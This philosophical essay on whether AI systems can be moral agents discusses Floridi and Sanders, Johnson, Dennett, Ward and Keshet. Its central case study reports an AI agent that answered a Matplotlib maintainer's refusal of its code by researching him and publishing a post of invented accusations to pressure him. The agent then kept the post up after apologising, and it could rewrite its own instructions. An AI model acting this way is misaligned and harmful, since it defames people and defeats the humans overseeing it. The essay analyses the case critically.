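Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W. Both record information about a patient, vary their decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other a program, but an observer who sees only how they interact, change and adapt cannot tell which is which. They argue that anyone who accepts this level of abstraction must count both as moral agents.

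Floridi and Sanders assess how good an agent is with a threshold function, which computes a value from the observables. People agree on a limit for this value, called the tolerance. The agent is good if the value always stays within the tolerance, and evil if any action pushes the value over it.

One of their examples is an email filter that learns its user's preferences. The function could be the percentage of messages that the filter missorts, with a tolerance of 2 per cent. If the filter missorts six out of 500 messages one week, the value is 1.2 per cent, which is within the tolerance. If it missorts 15 out of 500 the next week, the value is 3 per cent, which exceeds the tolerance and makes the filter evil.

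But perhaps the six mistakes were lost letters from a hospital, and the 15 were advertisements that got through. Most people would think the first week was worse. People could choose another function that gives ten points for a lost letter and one for an unwanted advertisement, with a tolerance of 50 points per 500 messages. The first week then scores 60 and fails, while the second scores 15 and passes. Neither function requires the filter to understand what a hospital letter is. Floridi and Sanders say that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement, and people also have to choose what to count.

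The method can also turn almost any standard of performance into a moral one. Floridi and Sanders imagine a commercial game in which the player's opponent is a program like MENACE. They would call the program unethical if it still lost after enough time to learn, because customers would win too easily and the game might fail in the market. Few people would call losing at noughts and crosses a moral failing, even in a product.

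### Being the source of a harm

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They call an agent accountable for something good or evil if the agent is its source. To be responsible, and so open to praise or blame, the agent must also have the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was accountable for these evils but not responsible.

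This is nearly the reverse of Gary Watson's usage, in which people are accountable when others may fairly blame or punish them. It also requires less than Watson's attributability, because an email filter can be the source of a harm that doesn't express anything the filter cares about. *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* argues that accountability makes sense only for conscious beings, since it seems irrational to praise or punish something that cannot feel pride or shame. The disagreement is partly about words, and "source" is a clearer word for what Floridi and Sanders mean by "accountable".

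Floridi and Sanders expected critics to object that programs have no purposes, intentions, freedom or responsibility. They answer the objection about purposes by saying that programs can behave in goal-directed ways. A test for such behaviour would not distinguish H from W, because both could pass it.

Floridi and Sanders argue that an observer should judge what an agent does, because nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mental states. In their view, whether the agent meant to do it matters only later, when someone asks whether it is responsible. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could still regard people as moral agents even if those people were zombies with no feelings or intentions. But intentions can be relevant even when they are hard to observe. The judges in *RP* could not look into the boy's mind either, and they asked for better evidence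 about it. Strawson's example of someone treading on a hand shows that people care about the intention itself, as well as the pain.

Floridi and Sanders say an agent is free enough if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently. MENACE can seem to meet this condition because the operator might have drawn a blue bead instead of a red one, but in that sense a roulette wheel meets it too, since it could have stopped at another number. Fischer and Ravizza's test is more useful because it concerns whether the process would have responded to a good reason to do otherwise. The operator changes the beads after each game in response to wins and losses, but MENACE would not respond to a reason to stop playing to win, such as the opponent being a small child in tears.

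Floridi and Sanders take the objection about responsibility most seriously, and they concede that blaming a program would be ridiculous. They answer that blame is only one part of morality. Parents evaluate what young children do before the children are responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog thinks it is playing a game, but they count it as a moral agent because it saves lives and so is a source of good. People can also identify a program as a source of evil and change it without blaming it, much as they build higher banks along a river after a flood.

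Floridi and Sanders's proposals for dealing with harmful programs fit this comparison. People could monitor and modify such a program, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup. Antivirus software already takes similar steps. These steps all reflect what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which people manage something without resenting it. Parents who correct a child also expect him to come to understand why he was wrong. Nobody expects that of a river or an email filter, so it is unclear what the term "moral agent" adds to "adaptable source of harm".

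Floridi and Sanders think calling a program a moral agent has a practical advantage. Large teams write software, often using parts that other people made, and others alter it for years afterwards. People who insist on finding a guilty human may blame someone unfairly. If they can recognise the program as the source of the problem, they can stop looking for a culprit and repair it. This is a good reason to investigate programs as well as people, but an investigator can do so without calling the program a moral agent. Brey (2014) suggests the more modest term "moral factors" for the parts of a network that have moral implications.

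### Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf on the designer's level

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They distinguish the user's level from the designer's, and describe programs as controlled by tables. Such a table is roughly a list that pairs each situation the program may face with what it does next. The program may be able to modify none, part or all of its table.

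A user who sees only the behaviour of a program with an unmodifiable table may think it acts much as a person would. The designer can see the table and knows that nothing the program encounters will change it. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that the fixed table distinguishes the program from a human being, and that the program is therefore not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

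They choose the designer's level because they want to know whether the designer can escape responsibility, and they can't answer that without considering the design. This partly fixes the weakness in the original method. A company can no longer make its program a moral agent by hiding the code, because the company can still see it.

But the argument about the fixed table may exclude too much. MENACE's boxes change, but someone could in principle write a much longer list of every possible arrangement of beads and how the operator should proceed in each, and nothing in a game would change that list. If fixed laws govern the human brain, the same might be true of a person, and it would be odd to excuse Ruth because someone had written down the laws. A fixed table seems to matter more when it is short enough that the designer could have foreseen every entry.

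Grodzinsky and colleagues also consider a program that can modify its entire table and has something like learning and intentionality. They argue that its designer still has strong moral responsibility. This is plausible, since the designer chose to release a program that could rewrite itself. But the designer's responsibility does not rule out the program being a moral agent, because more than one agent can be responsible for the same harm, as when one person hires another to kill someone.

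### Johnson's four conditions out of five

Johnson holds that computers meet four of her five conditions. When a computer turns off a life-support machine, its internal states cause an outward event and direct it at a result, and the event has an effect on someone it can harm. Computers fail the remaining condition because they do not have mental states that include an intending to act. Johnson adds that even if someone could interpret a computer's states as mental, it would still have no intendings that arise from freedom.

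Johnson considers the reply that some programs are not deterministic and learn to behave in ways their programmers cannot follow, so they may have something like Kant's noumenal self. She answers that people cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the respect that matters. That would justify saying that nobody knows whether such a program is free, but not her stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

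Johnson does not think this makes computers morally neutral. A search engine's designers decided how it turns typed words into a list of results, and its user types those words for a purpose. Unlike stones, computers therefore carry the aims of the people who design and use them. She calls them moral entities and thinks a moral evaluation should cover the designer, the artefact and the user together.

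Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after soldiers laid it. Neither the soldiers nor the designer intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why any sufficient weight would set it off. Describing the explosion as if it were a rockfall would leave out most of what was wrong with it.

Johnson extends this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in them. The program learns from each attempt which method works best, so its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it gets in. Floridi and Sanders could count it as a moral agent. Johnson thinks the learning makes no important difference, because someone programmed how the program learns. The designer and user took a risk by releasing something they did not fully understand.

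This is consistent with Johnson's principle that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. The people involved could foresee that the program would break into computers, even if they could not foresee which method it would use. The principle would matter more if a program designed for something harmless began to break into computers.

From these examples, Johnson concludes that levels of abstraction which separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to the debate about moral agency. She also thinks they are dangerous, because they encourage the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that nobody can control it. Her argument is convincing when the question is who was at fault for the landmine, but to find out whether a machine itself can intend anything, we would also need to know what goes on inside it.

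### Whether it matters that people make computers

Johnson relies heavily on the distinction between natural things and things that people make. She admits that the distinction is not always clear, since a stick becomes a tool when a hunter throws it, and genetically modified crops are partly natural. Those cases do little to weaken her argument. Artefacts with wants of their own would be a greater problem for anyone who thinks that human design rules out intention.

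Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that some robots can be moral agents, and he uses guide dogs as one of his main comparisons. He points out that a guide dog is in a sense a technology, because people have bred dogs for human purposes for thousands of years. But it still has wants of its own. A more fanciful example is an exact copy of Ruth that an engineer assembles cell by cell. If the copy wanted quiet and decided to cut off the neighbour's power, it would be strange to say that being made by an engineer prevented her from intending to do so.

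In a revised version of the paper, Sullins discusses an argument by Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, which represented a good act, or to drop it, which represented a bad one. Bringsjord argued that PERI could only do what its program determined. If the programmers added a random factor, chance would determine the result, and PERI would still not choose freely. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry also shape what people choose, so the argument would exclude humans from moral agency too.

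That reply is fair, but a person about to drop something can consider whether it will break or whom it might hit. PERI has no reasons of its own for holding on to the globe or dropping it, and it would still have none if its program had come about by accident.

Human design might also matter because the designer chooses the beliefs and desires that a machine will later act on. This resembles secretly manipulating a person, and we would hesitate to blame someone for a choice that a manipulator had arranged. JoJo's father did something similar to his son. But a machine that could recognise and correct mistaken values its designers had given it would have the ability that Wolf thought JoJo lacked.

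Johnson is therefore right that people should examine a machine's designers and users whenever it does harm. But the fact that people made the machine does not prove that it cannot also be an agent. Her argument that it cannot be one depends on its lack of mental states, or on a kind of freedom that nobody has a test for.

### Apparent intentions and a machine's own reasons

Sullins sets three requirements for a robot to be a moral agent. It must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. It must behave in ways that observers can explain only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm. Its behaviour must also show an understanding of responsibility to another moral agent. A remotely controlled surgical robot fails the first requirement, because a human operator makes the decisions. A robot nurse that decided for itself how to care for patients, and seemed to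 recognise a duty to them, could meet all three.

Sullins says that the robot's beliefs and intentions may be merely apparent. His view is therefore close to Floridi and Sanders's, although he requires responsibility, which takes more than the ability to cause harm. His view also faces a version of the MENACE problem, because a patient may be able to explain the robot nurse's behaviour only by saying that it wants to help, while its engineer can explain it from the code. Davidson's heat-seeking missile raises the same doubt about whether the intention is real.

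Thomas Powers, who had worked with Johnson on the five conditions, requires real intentions. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), he criticises the debate for neglecting what has to happen inside a computer when it acts. On his account, an agent is a moral agent if it acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. Those reasons consist of intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, which must cause its actions. He thinks future computers could meet this requirement without being conscious.

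Powers begins his argument that this is possible with materialism, the view that everything about a person, including the mind, is physical. If physical processes made humans into moral agents, humans have "no undesignable soul" that a computer would have to lack. Critics may object that nobody will ever find a reason among a computer's circuits. Powers replies that nobody can identify a person's reason for acting with a particular arrangement of neurons either. People explain actions by reasons at a different level from the one they use to describe brains or circuits.

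This reply removes an objection, but it gives no positive evidence that any computer has reasons. No reasons are visible in the email filter's circuits, or in a washing machine's. Powers says that a computer's intentional states must be about things outside it and must cause its behaviour. He says we would be tempted to treat a computer that killed a man called Jones as a moral agent if its intentional states caused the killing through the normal operation of the software and not through a bug. The exception for bugs resembles the one Davidson had to make for the nervous climber.

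Powers's definition also faces the difficulty raised in *RP*, because the boy would meet it whether or not he knew that what he did was seriously wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Powers hopes that future computers will act on moral reasons, recognise other beings as separate from themselves and value them. A computer that did this would have much of what normative competence requires, but one that only met his definition might not.

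The definition is hard to apply to a real machine. An investigator would need to find states in the program that represent the victim and the aim, and show that changing those states would change what the program does. The operator of MENACE can do something like this by opening a matchbox, but he finds only beads that stand for squares on a board, and they do so only because Michie decided they should.

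## An AI agent that attacked a programmer in print: did it intend to?

MENACE's matchboxes contained no information about its opponent, but in February 2026 an AI agent published 1,100 words about the motives of Scott Shambaugh, who had refused its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three later posts describe what the agent did and what he could find out about it.

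The program was a language-model agent, a system with a goal and a memory in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools. It used the name MJ Rathbun. Its operator ran it on OpenClaw, free software for running such agents on a personal computer.

### The refusal and the attack

Matplotlib's maintainers mark some easy tasks "Good first issue". Willison (2026) reported that the agent answered one of these with a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. Shambaugh had set the task aside for new programmers. He says he spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to write the code, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. The project also required every contribution to involve a human who understood the change. He closed the request and regarded this as routine.

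The agent searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material about him, then published a post on its own website. The post called him a hypocrite and claimed that he had refused the code because he was insecure and feared that AI would make him worthless. It also presented invented details as facts. The agent linked to the post in the discussion of its request and added, as Willison quotes it, "Judge the code, not the coder." A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". The agent later published an apology, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

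The attack had some effect, since Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. It therefore easily meets Johnson's conditions that there be an outward event and that the event affect someone it can harm. Her requirement that mental states, including an intention to act, caused the event is harder to meet.

### The agent's instructions and its operator

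A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This only produces more text, but in an agent, the surrounding program runs some of that text as commands. If the model writes a command to post a comment on GitHub, the website where Matplotlib's volunteers manage their code, the program runs the command and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

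The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent stores its memory in files and loads them each time it starts. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. Scheduled reminders start new sessions without any message from the operator. In a typical session, a reminder might start the program, the model might write a command to check GitHub for mentions, and the output might show that someone has closed a request.

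According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February in a statement that Shambaugh published. The operator called the project a social experiment and said the agent's main task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently about its work, and had switched it between models from several companies. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

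The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. The operator's statement includes the words "did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator denies giving any direction in the sentences around them, so a "not" is probably missing. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to "act more professional" and otherwise left it running.

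SOUL.md described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions and not to let humans or AI bully it, and one line read "Don't stand down." The rule labelled as the only real one began "Don't be an asshole." Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

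Shambaugh found that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Its long posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. He estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These figures are one man's judgement, and the operator's story cannot be checked. If the operator did order the attack, the operator intended it, whether or not the agent did too. The philosophical problem arises in the more likely case, where no human had the attack in mind before it appeared.

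### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the thing will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer works out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer does best with the intentional stance, expecting it to protect its queen, for example, because nobody can follow its circuits during a game.

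For Dennett, a system that people can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it has them. But the method must let us predict something that a simpler description would not. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, adds nothing to what we can already predict from its weight.

The intentional stance suits MJ Rathbun fairly well. Its operator could not explain the attack from the design, and the physical stance would require tracing an enormous number of calculations. It is much easier to say that the agent wanted its code accepted, believed Shambaugh was preventing this and tried to pressure him. This also explains why it posted the link where other maintainers would see it.

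But people worked out that explanation after the attack. A good test of the intentional stance is whether it predicts what happens next. An observer who thought the agent attacked anyone who refused its code would have expected more attacks, but Shambaugh says there were none. The observer could add that the agent had changed its mind or was following the operator's advice to be more professional. Either may be true, but if observers can explain every surprise by adding another belief, the intentional stance loses the predictive power that was supposed to justify it.

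Some people said that OpenClaw agents are only computers playing characters. Shambaugh replied that this makes no difference to the victim, just as it makes no difference to a householder whether a burglar is a career criminal or is trying out the lifestyle. Playing a character also makes less difference to intention than one might expect. An actor who plays a burglar on stage does not intend to steal, but an actor who stays in character while taking a neighbour's silver does. If the character's aims controlled which commands the agent ran, they functioned as the agent's own aims.

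Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that the intentional stance only helps people to model a system, and does not make the system's supposed beliefs mean anything to it. Dennett would deny that there is anything more to find. It is hard to be satisfied with that answer, because the intentional stance also works quite well on Davidson's heat-seeking missile. The natural next step is to look for something inside the agent that functions as a belief or a desire.

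### Beliefs and desires in a text file

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, according to the leading theories of belief and desire, language agents have both. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and speak as if it were true. Others hold that a belief is an inner representation that plays the right part in causing behaviour. A third group, which includes Dennett, holds that whether a system has a belief depends on how well attributing it makes sense of what the system does.

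They draw on *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town of 25 characters. A language model controlled each character, using a written record of that character's experiences and plans. The experimenters gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, they passed the news on, and several turned up. The program stored her plan as sentences, then retrieved them and used them to choose her next action, which is nearly all that a desire has to do on the representational theory.

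The same argument applies to MJ Rathbun's files. Some sentences in them seem to have guided the agent, and others seem not to have. What it did after the refusal fits "Don't stand down" but not "Don't be an asshole", even though the second was in the same file, under a heading that made it the most important rule. So a sentence's presence in memory doesn't show that it worked as a desire. To find out which sentences did, an investigator would have to remove them one at a time and see what changed.

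The agent's program loaded the file containing these sentences and acted on it while its operator was elsewhere, whereas the shopper's list guides nobody until a person reads it. A critic might still say that the sentences have only derived aboutness, like the word "butter" on the list, because their words got their meanings from people who speak English. But so did most of the words in which a person frames a complicated plan, and nobody concludes that the plan belongs to the other speakers.

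Patrick Butlin instead asks how a system learned to do what it does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) he contrasts supervised learning with reinforcement learning. In the first, a system improves its output for each separate input by comparison with a correct example. In the second, it receives rewards and learns to produce outputs whose effects lead to more reward later. Butlin argues that only the second kind of system is an agent, because it has learned to use the effects of its outputs on the world. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* he adds that a system that also uses a model of its environment to predict what will happen, and chooses on that basis, can reasonably count as acting for reasons.

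MENACE is a minimal agent by the first of these tests, since its operator uses beads to reward it for moves that lead to a win. It fails the second because it does not look ahead. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning in a later stage of training language models, so Butlin's argument applies to these models to some extent. It applies less to MJ Rathbun. Its operator did not say how the companies had trained the models behind it, and nobody rewarded or punished the agent for its dealings with Shambaugh. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, point out that many language agents do not learn through reward and punishment. The agent may have anticipated how people would respond, using a general skill that its model learned elsewhere, but nobody can tell without a record of the text that the model produced before the attack.

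### Whether borrowed goals count

Another objection is that even if the agent had goals, none were its own. The operator told it to improve scientific software, and the companies that trained its models decided what those models would tend to do. Johnson takes a similar view of artefacts in general.

A person can usually intend to pursue a goal that came from somebody else. A hired killer gets his target from a client and still intends to kill. But he has his own reason for taking the job, such as the money, whereas MJ Rathbun never agreed to fix bugs and had no such reason to. This difference is real, but it becomes less clear when we consider where people's own reasons come from. People don't choose to want food or company and, as Wolf pointed out, they don't create their own deepest values.

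The objection is stronger if it concerns how easily the goals could change. The operator could have given the agent a new purpose at its next session by rewriting a few lines of SOUL.md, and the agent might have pursued it just as readily. This makes it doubtful that the attack expressed anything the agent cared about, which is what Watson's attributability requires. But the agent could still have had a goal at the time, just as Ruth would still have wanted quiet when she pushed the switch even if a pill could have removed that wish.

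Borrowed goals also do not explain the attack itself. In Johnson's example, the soldiers' intentions explain most of what their landmine does, but the operator's aim of getting bugs fixed does not explain an essay about a volunteer's insecurity. On the more likely account, the agent took its goal from the operator and arrived at the means without anyone suggesting it. If anyone or anything intended to put pressure on Shambaugh, it was the agent, but this does not prove that the intention existed.

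### A test that asks what would have happened otherwise

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that an experimenter can apply without settling what beliefs and desires are. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but would have no reason to if they were certain to grow anyway. Then she intends to make them grow. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have served it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed.

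The definition separates what an agent aims at from the side effects it foresees. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Anscombe reached a similar verdict about the man at the pump who says he did not care about the poison.

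Alice might also give to charity for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues allow for this by letting a set of outcomes together provide the reason. They require the smallest set that works, so that an irrelevant result, such as getting the charity's newsletter, does not slip in. The central condition is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

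Here π is the agent's policy, or rule for choosing what to do, and π̂ is an alternative policy. U is what the agent values, and E is the average it expects. Y is the set of outcomes under test, and W is the set of circumstances in which the experimenter fixes them. The left side is the value the agent expects from following π. The right side is the value it would expect from following π̂ if, in those circumstances, the outcomes in Y were the same as under π. If the right side is at least as large, and no smaller Y or W would make this true, the agent intends those outcomes in those circumstances.

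Suppose, for illustration, that MJ Rathbun assigned a value of 10 to having its code accepted and valued nothing else. Suppose also that it expected an attack to succeed in 30 per cent of possible circumstances, and silence to succeed in none. The attack then has an expected value of 3, and silence has 0. Now suppose Matplotlib were guaranteed to accept the code in exactly the circumstances in which the attack would have worked. Silence would then also be worth 3, so the condition holds, and on these assumptions the agent attacked with the intention of getting its code accepted. The attack's failure does not matter, because the calculation uses the agent's own expectations.

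Whether the agent intended to harm Shambaugh depends on how it expected the attack to work. If it expected the damage to his reputation to make him give way, it intended the harm as a means, because silence would have been just as good if the damage were guaranteed to happen anyway. If it expected the post to persuade other maintainers that the code was good, the harm was a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car, because silence would still have been worth 0 even with the damage guaranteed. The agent might also have valued neither outcome and written the post only because it was following instructions to blog often and call things out.

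The values in this example are invented, and nobody knows what, if anything, the agent valued. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. The experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system does what is best for it under every such change and departs from its alternative only when it gains from doing so. Real systems meet these assumptions only roughly, if at all.

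Their tests show that the idea is useful but limited. In CoinRun, a video game, other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, so by the same definition it had intended to get the coin.

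Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him seek medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

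One result was apparently wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. The same doubt applies to the ambulance example, since mentioning an ambulance may simply make a different kind of answer more likely. These were short demonstrations with one model, and any difference in meaning counted as a change of behaviour.

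An experimenter could try something similar with MJ Rathbun by restoring its files from before the attack, letting it receive the refusal, and having a second maintainer accept the code moments later. If it usually attacked Shambaugh in the original situation but not in this one, that would be good evidence that it attacked to get its code accepted. In another version, someone else would publish an equally damaging post first. If the agent then stayed silent, it probably attacked for the sake of the damage. But the original agent would be hard to recreate, because the operator kept switching models, the agent could rewrite its own personality file, and Shambaugh had no record of its activity outside GitHub. For now, the link in the discussion and the demand to judge the code best support the view that it wanted its code accepted. There is much less evidence that it wanted to hurt Shambaugh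 for the sake of hurting him.

Even a clear result would not establish everything that the standard account requires. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm, so under the behavioural version it could count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. They also distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional action and from mental states that are about something. And the definition assumes that the agent made a decision. It can be used to identify what the climber would have been aiming at if he had chosen to let go, but not whether he chose to or merely lost his grip.

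### Keshet's argument against moral responsibility

Keshet thinks that no amount of evidence about behaviour would help. His argument concerns transformer-based systems, which include most current language models, and has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency. An agent's action has to express a commitment that the agent can answer for, as a deliberate deception does and an epileptic seizure does not.
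2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic aboutness and the capacity for self-attributed action. The agent's states must mean something to the agent, and it must be able to regard what it does as its own doing.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic aboutness nor the capacity for self-attributed action, so they do not have free will in this sense.

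He concludes that they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. The third premise is unnecessary, because the conclusion follows from the other three. The first is close to Watson's and Strawson's ideas and is fairly easy to accept. The second would also exclude companies, because their policies have only derived aboutness. Anyone who agrees with List about companies will therefore reject it.

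The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which Keshet supports partly by describing how developers train these systems. He says the model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote, always continuing from that text rather than from its own output. He adds that sampling, the random choice of a token according to its probability, happens only when people use the model, not during training.

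That is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it is wrong about models that developers then train by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Long Ouyang and colleagues described such a method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes sampling a group of answers to each question and comparing their scores. For example, if one of four answers to a sum is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the right answer more likely because it scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the wrong answers less likely because each scored 0.25 below it.

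This is close to what MENACE's operator does with the beads. It removes one of Keshet's reasons for saying that such a model never generates anything for itself or corrects itself in training. It is also the kind of learning that Butlin thinks makes a system an agent. But it does not refute the fourth premise, because MENACE also learns from its own random choices, and nobody thinks it is committed to playing in the corner.

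Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing. A developer can switch sampling off so that the program always takes the most probable token, and an agent that runs this way has at least as good a claim to have chosen its actions as one that samples. If a language model ever makes a choice, it must do so when it computes the probabilities. Keshet says that this computation is statistical selection, not the weighing of reasons. Powers's reply about neurons applies here too, but someone would still have to show that the model weighs reasons.

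His case against intrinsic aboutness also relies on Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad argued that a system that has only ever dealt with text cannot connect its symbols to the things they stand for. This worry is serious for words such as "pain", but less so for a pull request, which consists of text and which MJ Rathbun could open, edit and find closed. If the agent's states were about anything, they were more likely to be about the code than about Shambaugh's fear of becoming worthless, which the agent apparently made up.

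The evidence is mixed on whether the agent attributed its actions to itself. It described them in the first person and apologised. In a later comment that Shambaugh quotes, it argued about who was responsible and said "I can only operate within the parameters I was given." That sounds like an excuse, and people who make excuses usually accept that the act was theirs. But the agent also claimed to have deployed itself, which confuses it with its operator. Keshet would say that it had only produced the sort of text people write after a scandal.

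A better test is whether the apology made any difference. A person who takes responsibility for a cruel article usually withdraws it. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, written by a bioethicist, argues that an agent can simulate regret but cannot repair the damage. This agent, however, controlled the website and could have repaired some of the damage by deleting the post. It didn't, which counts against the idea that it had committed itself to anything by apologising. But this is evidence about one badly supervised agent, and Keshet's premise covers every system of this kind.

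### Intentional, reflective and rational agency

Long and colleagues distinguish three levels of agency, each including the one before. They were writing about whether AI systems might be moral patients, but the levels also help in judging how much agency the Matplotlib case is evidence for.

An intentional agent has states that represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do, and together these turn what it perceives into action. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions. A rational agent can also ask whether they are justified, and can adopt principles as rules for its conduct. Korsgaard's normative self-government belongs at this highest level.

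The evidence moderately supports the view that MJ Rathbun had intentional agency, if the mental states this requires need only play the right functional role and need not be conscious. The agent gathered information, wrote a text that suited an apparent aim and published it where it might have an effect. Long and colleagues are more cautious about language agents in general. They describe these systems as a significant step towards robust agency, their term for all three levels, but do not claim that any of them has it. A replication of the kind that Ward's definition suggests would be better evidence of intention than anything the agent wrote about itself.

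The agent showed some signs of reflective agency, but most of them have a simpler explanation. It could rewrite the description of its own character, and in a post about its configuration it wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." A reflective agent would change such a file because it had considered one of its aims and rejected it. Shambaugh thinks the file may instead have drifted at random through repeated small edits. The operator does not know which lines the agent changed or why.

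On rational agency, the record contains many principles but little evidence that they governed what the agent did. The attack appealed to the principle that maintainers should judge code on its merits. An agent that held this as a rule for its own conduct might have considered Shambaugh's reason for refusing, which was that the task was meant to teach a beginner. The post left that reason out and discussed his character. SOUL.md contained one rule about how to treat people, but the record doesn't show whether the model judged that the post complied with it or never applied the rule to the post.

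## Language models and moral reasons: can they understand what they are blamed for?

Even if MJ Rathbun intended to pressure Shambaugh into accepting its code, that alone would not make it fair to blame the agent. RP intended what he did to his brother, but the High Court acquitted him because nobody had proved he knew it was seriously wrong. People would likewise need evidence that MJ Rathbun had normative competence, meaning that it could recognise the hurt to Shambaugh as a reason not to publish and could have held back for that reason.

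In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving an appropriate answer, from moral competence, which is giving it because of the considerations that make it appropriate. A model trained on human writing may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. A well-written essay on cruelty would therefore not be enough to show moral competence. They recommend tests designed to catch imitation as well as tests that a competent model should pass.

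For example, an experimenter could change a fact that matters, such as whether a patient agreed to an operation, and then change something that doesn't, such as the order of the possible answers. A competent model's answer should depend on the patient's consent but not on the order.

### Answers that change with the wording

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people in three studies, with 285, 474 and 491 participants. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the first study used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The third used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

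The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required none, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. This preference may not be a mistake, since some philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it.

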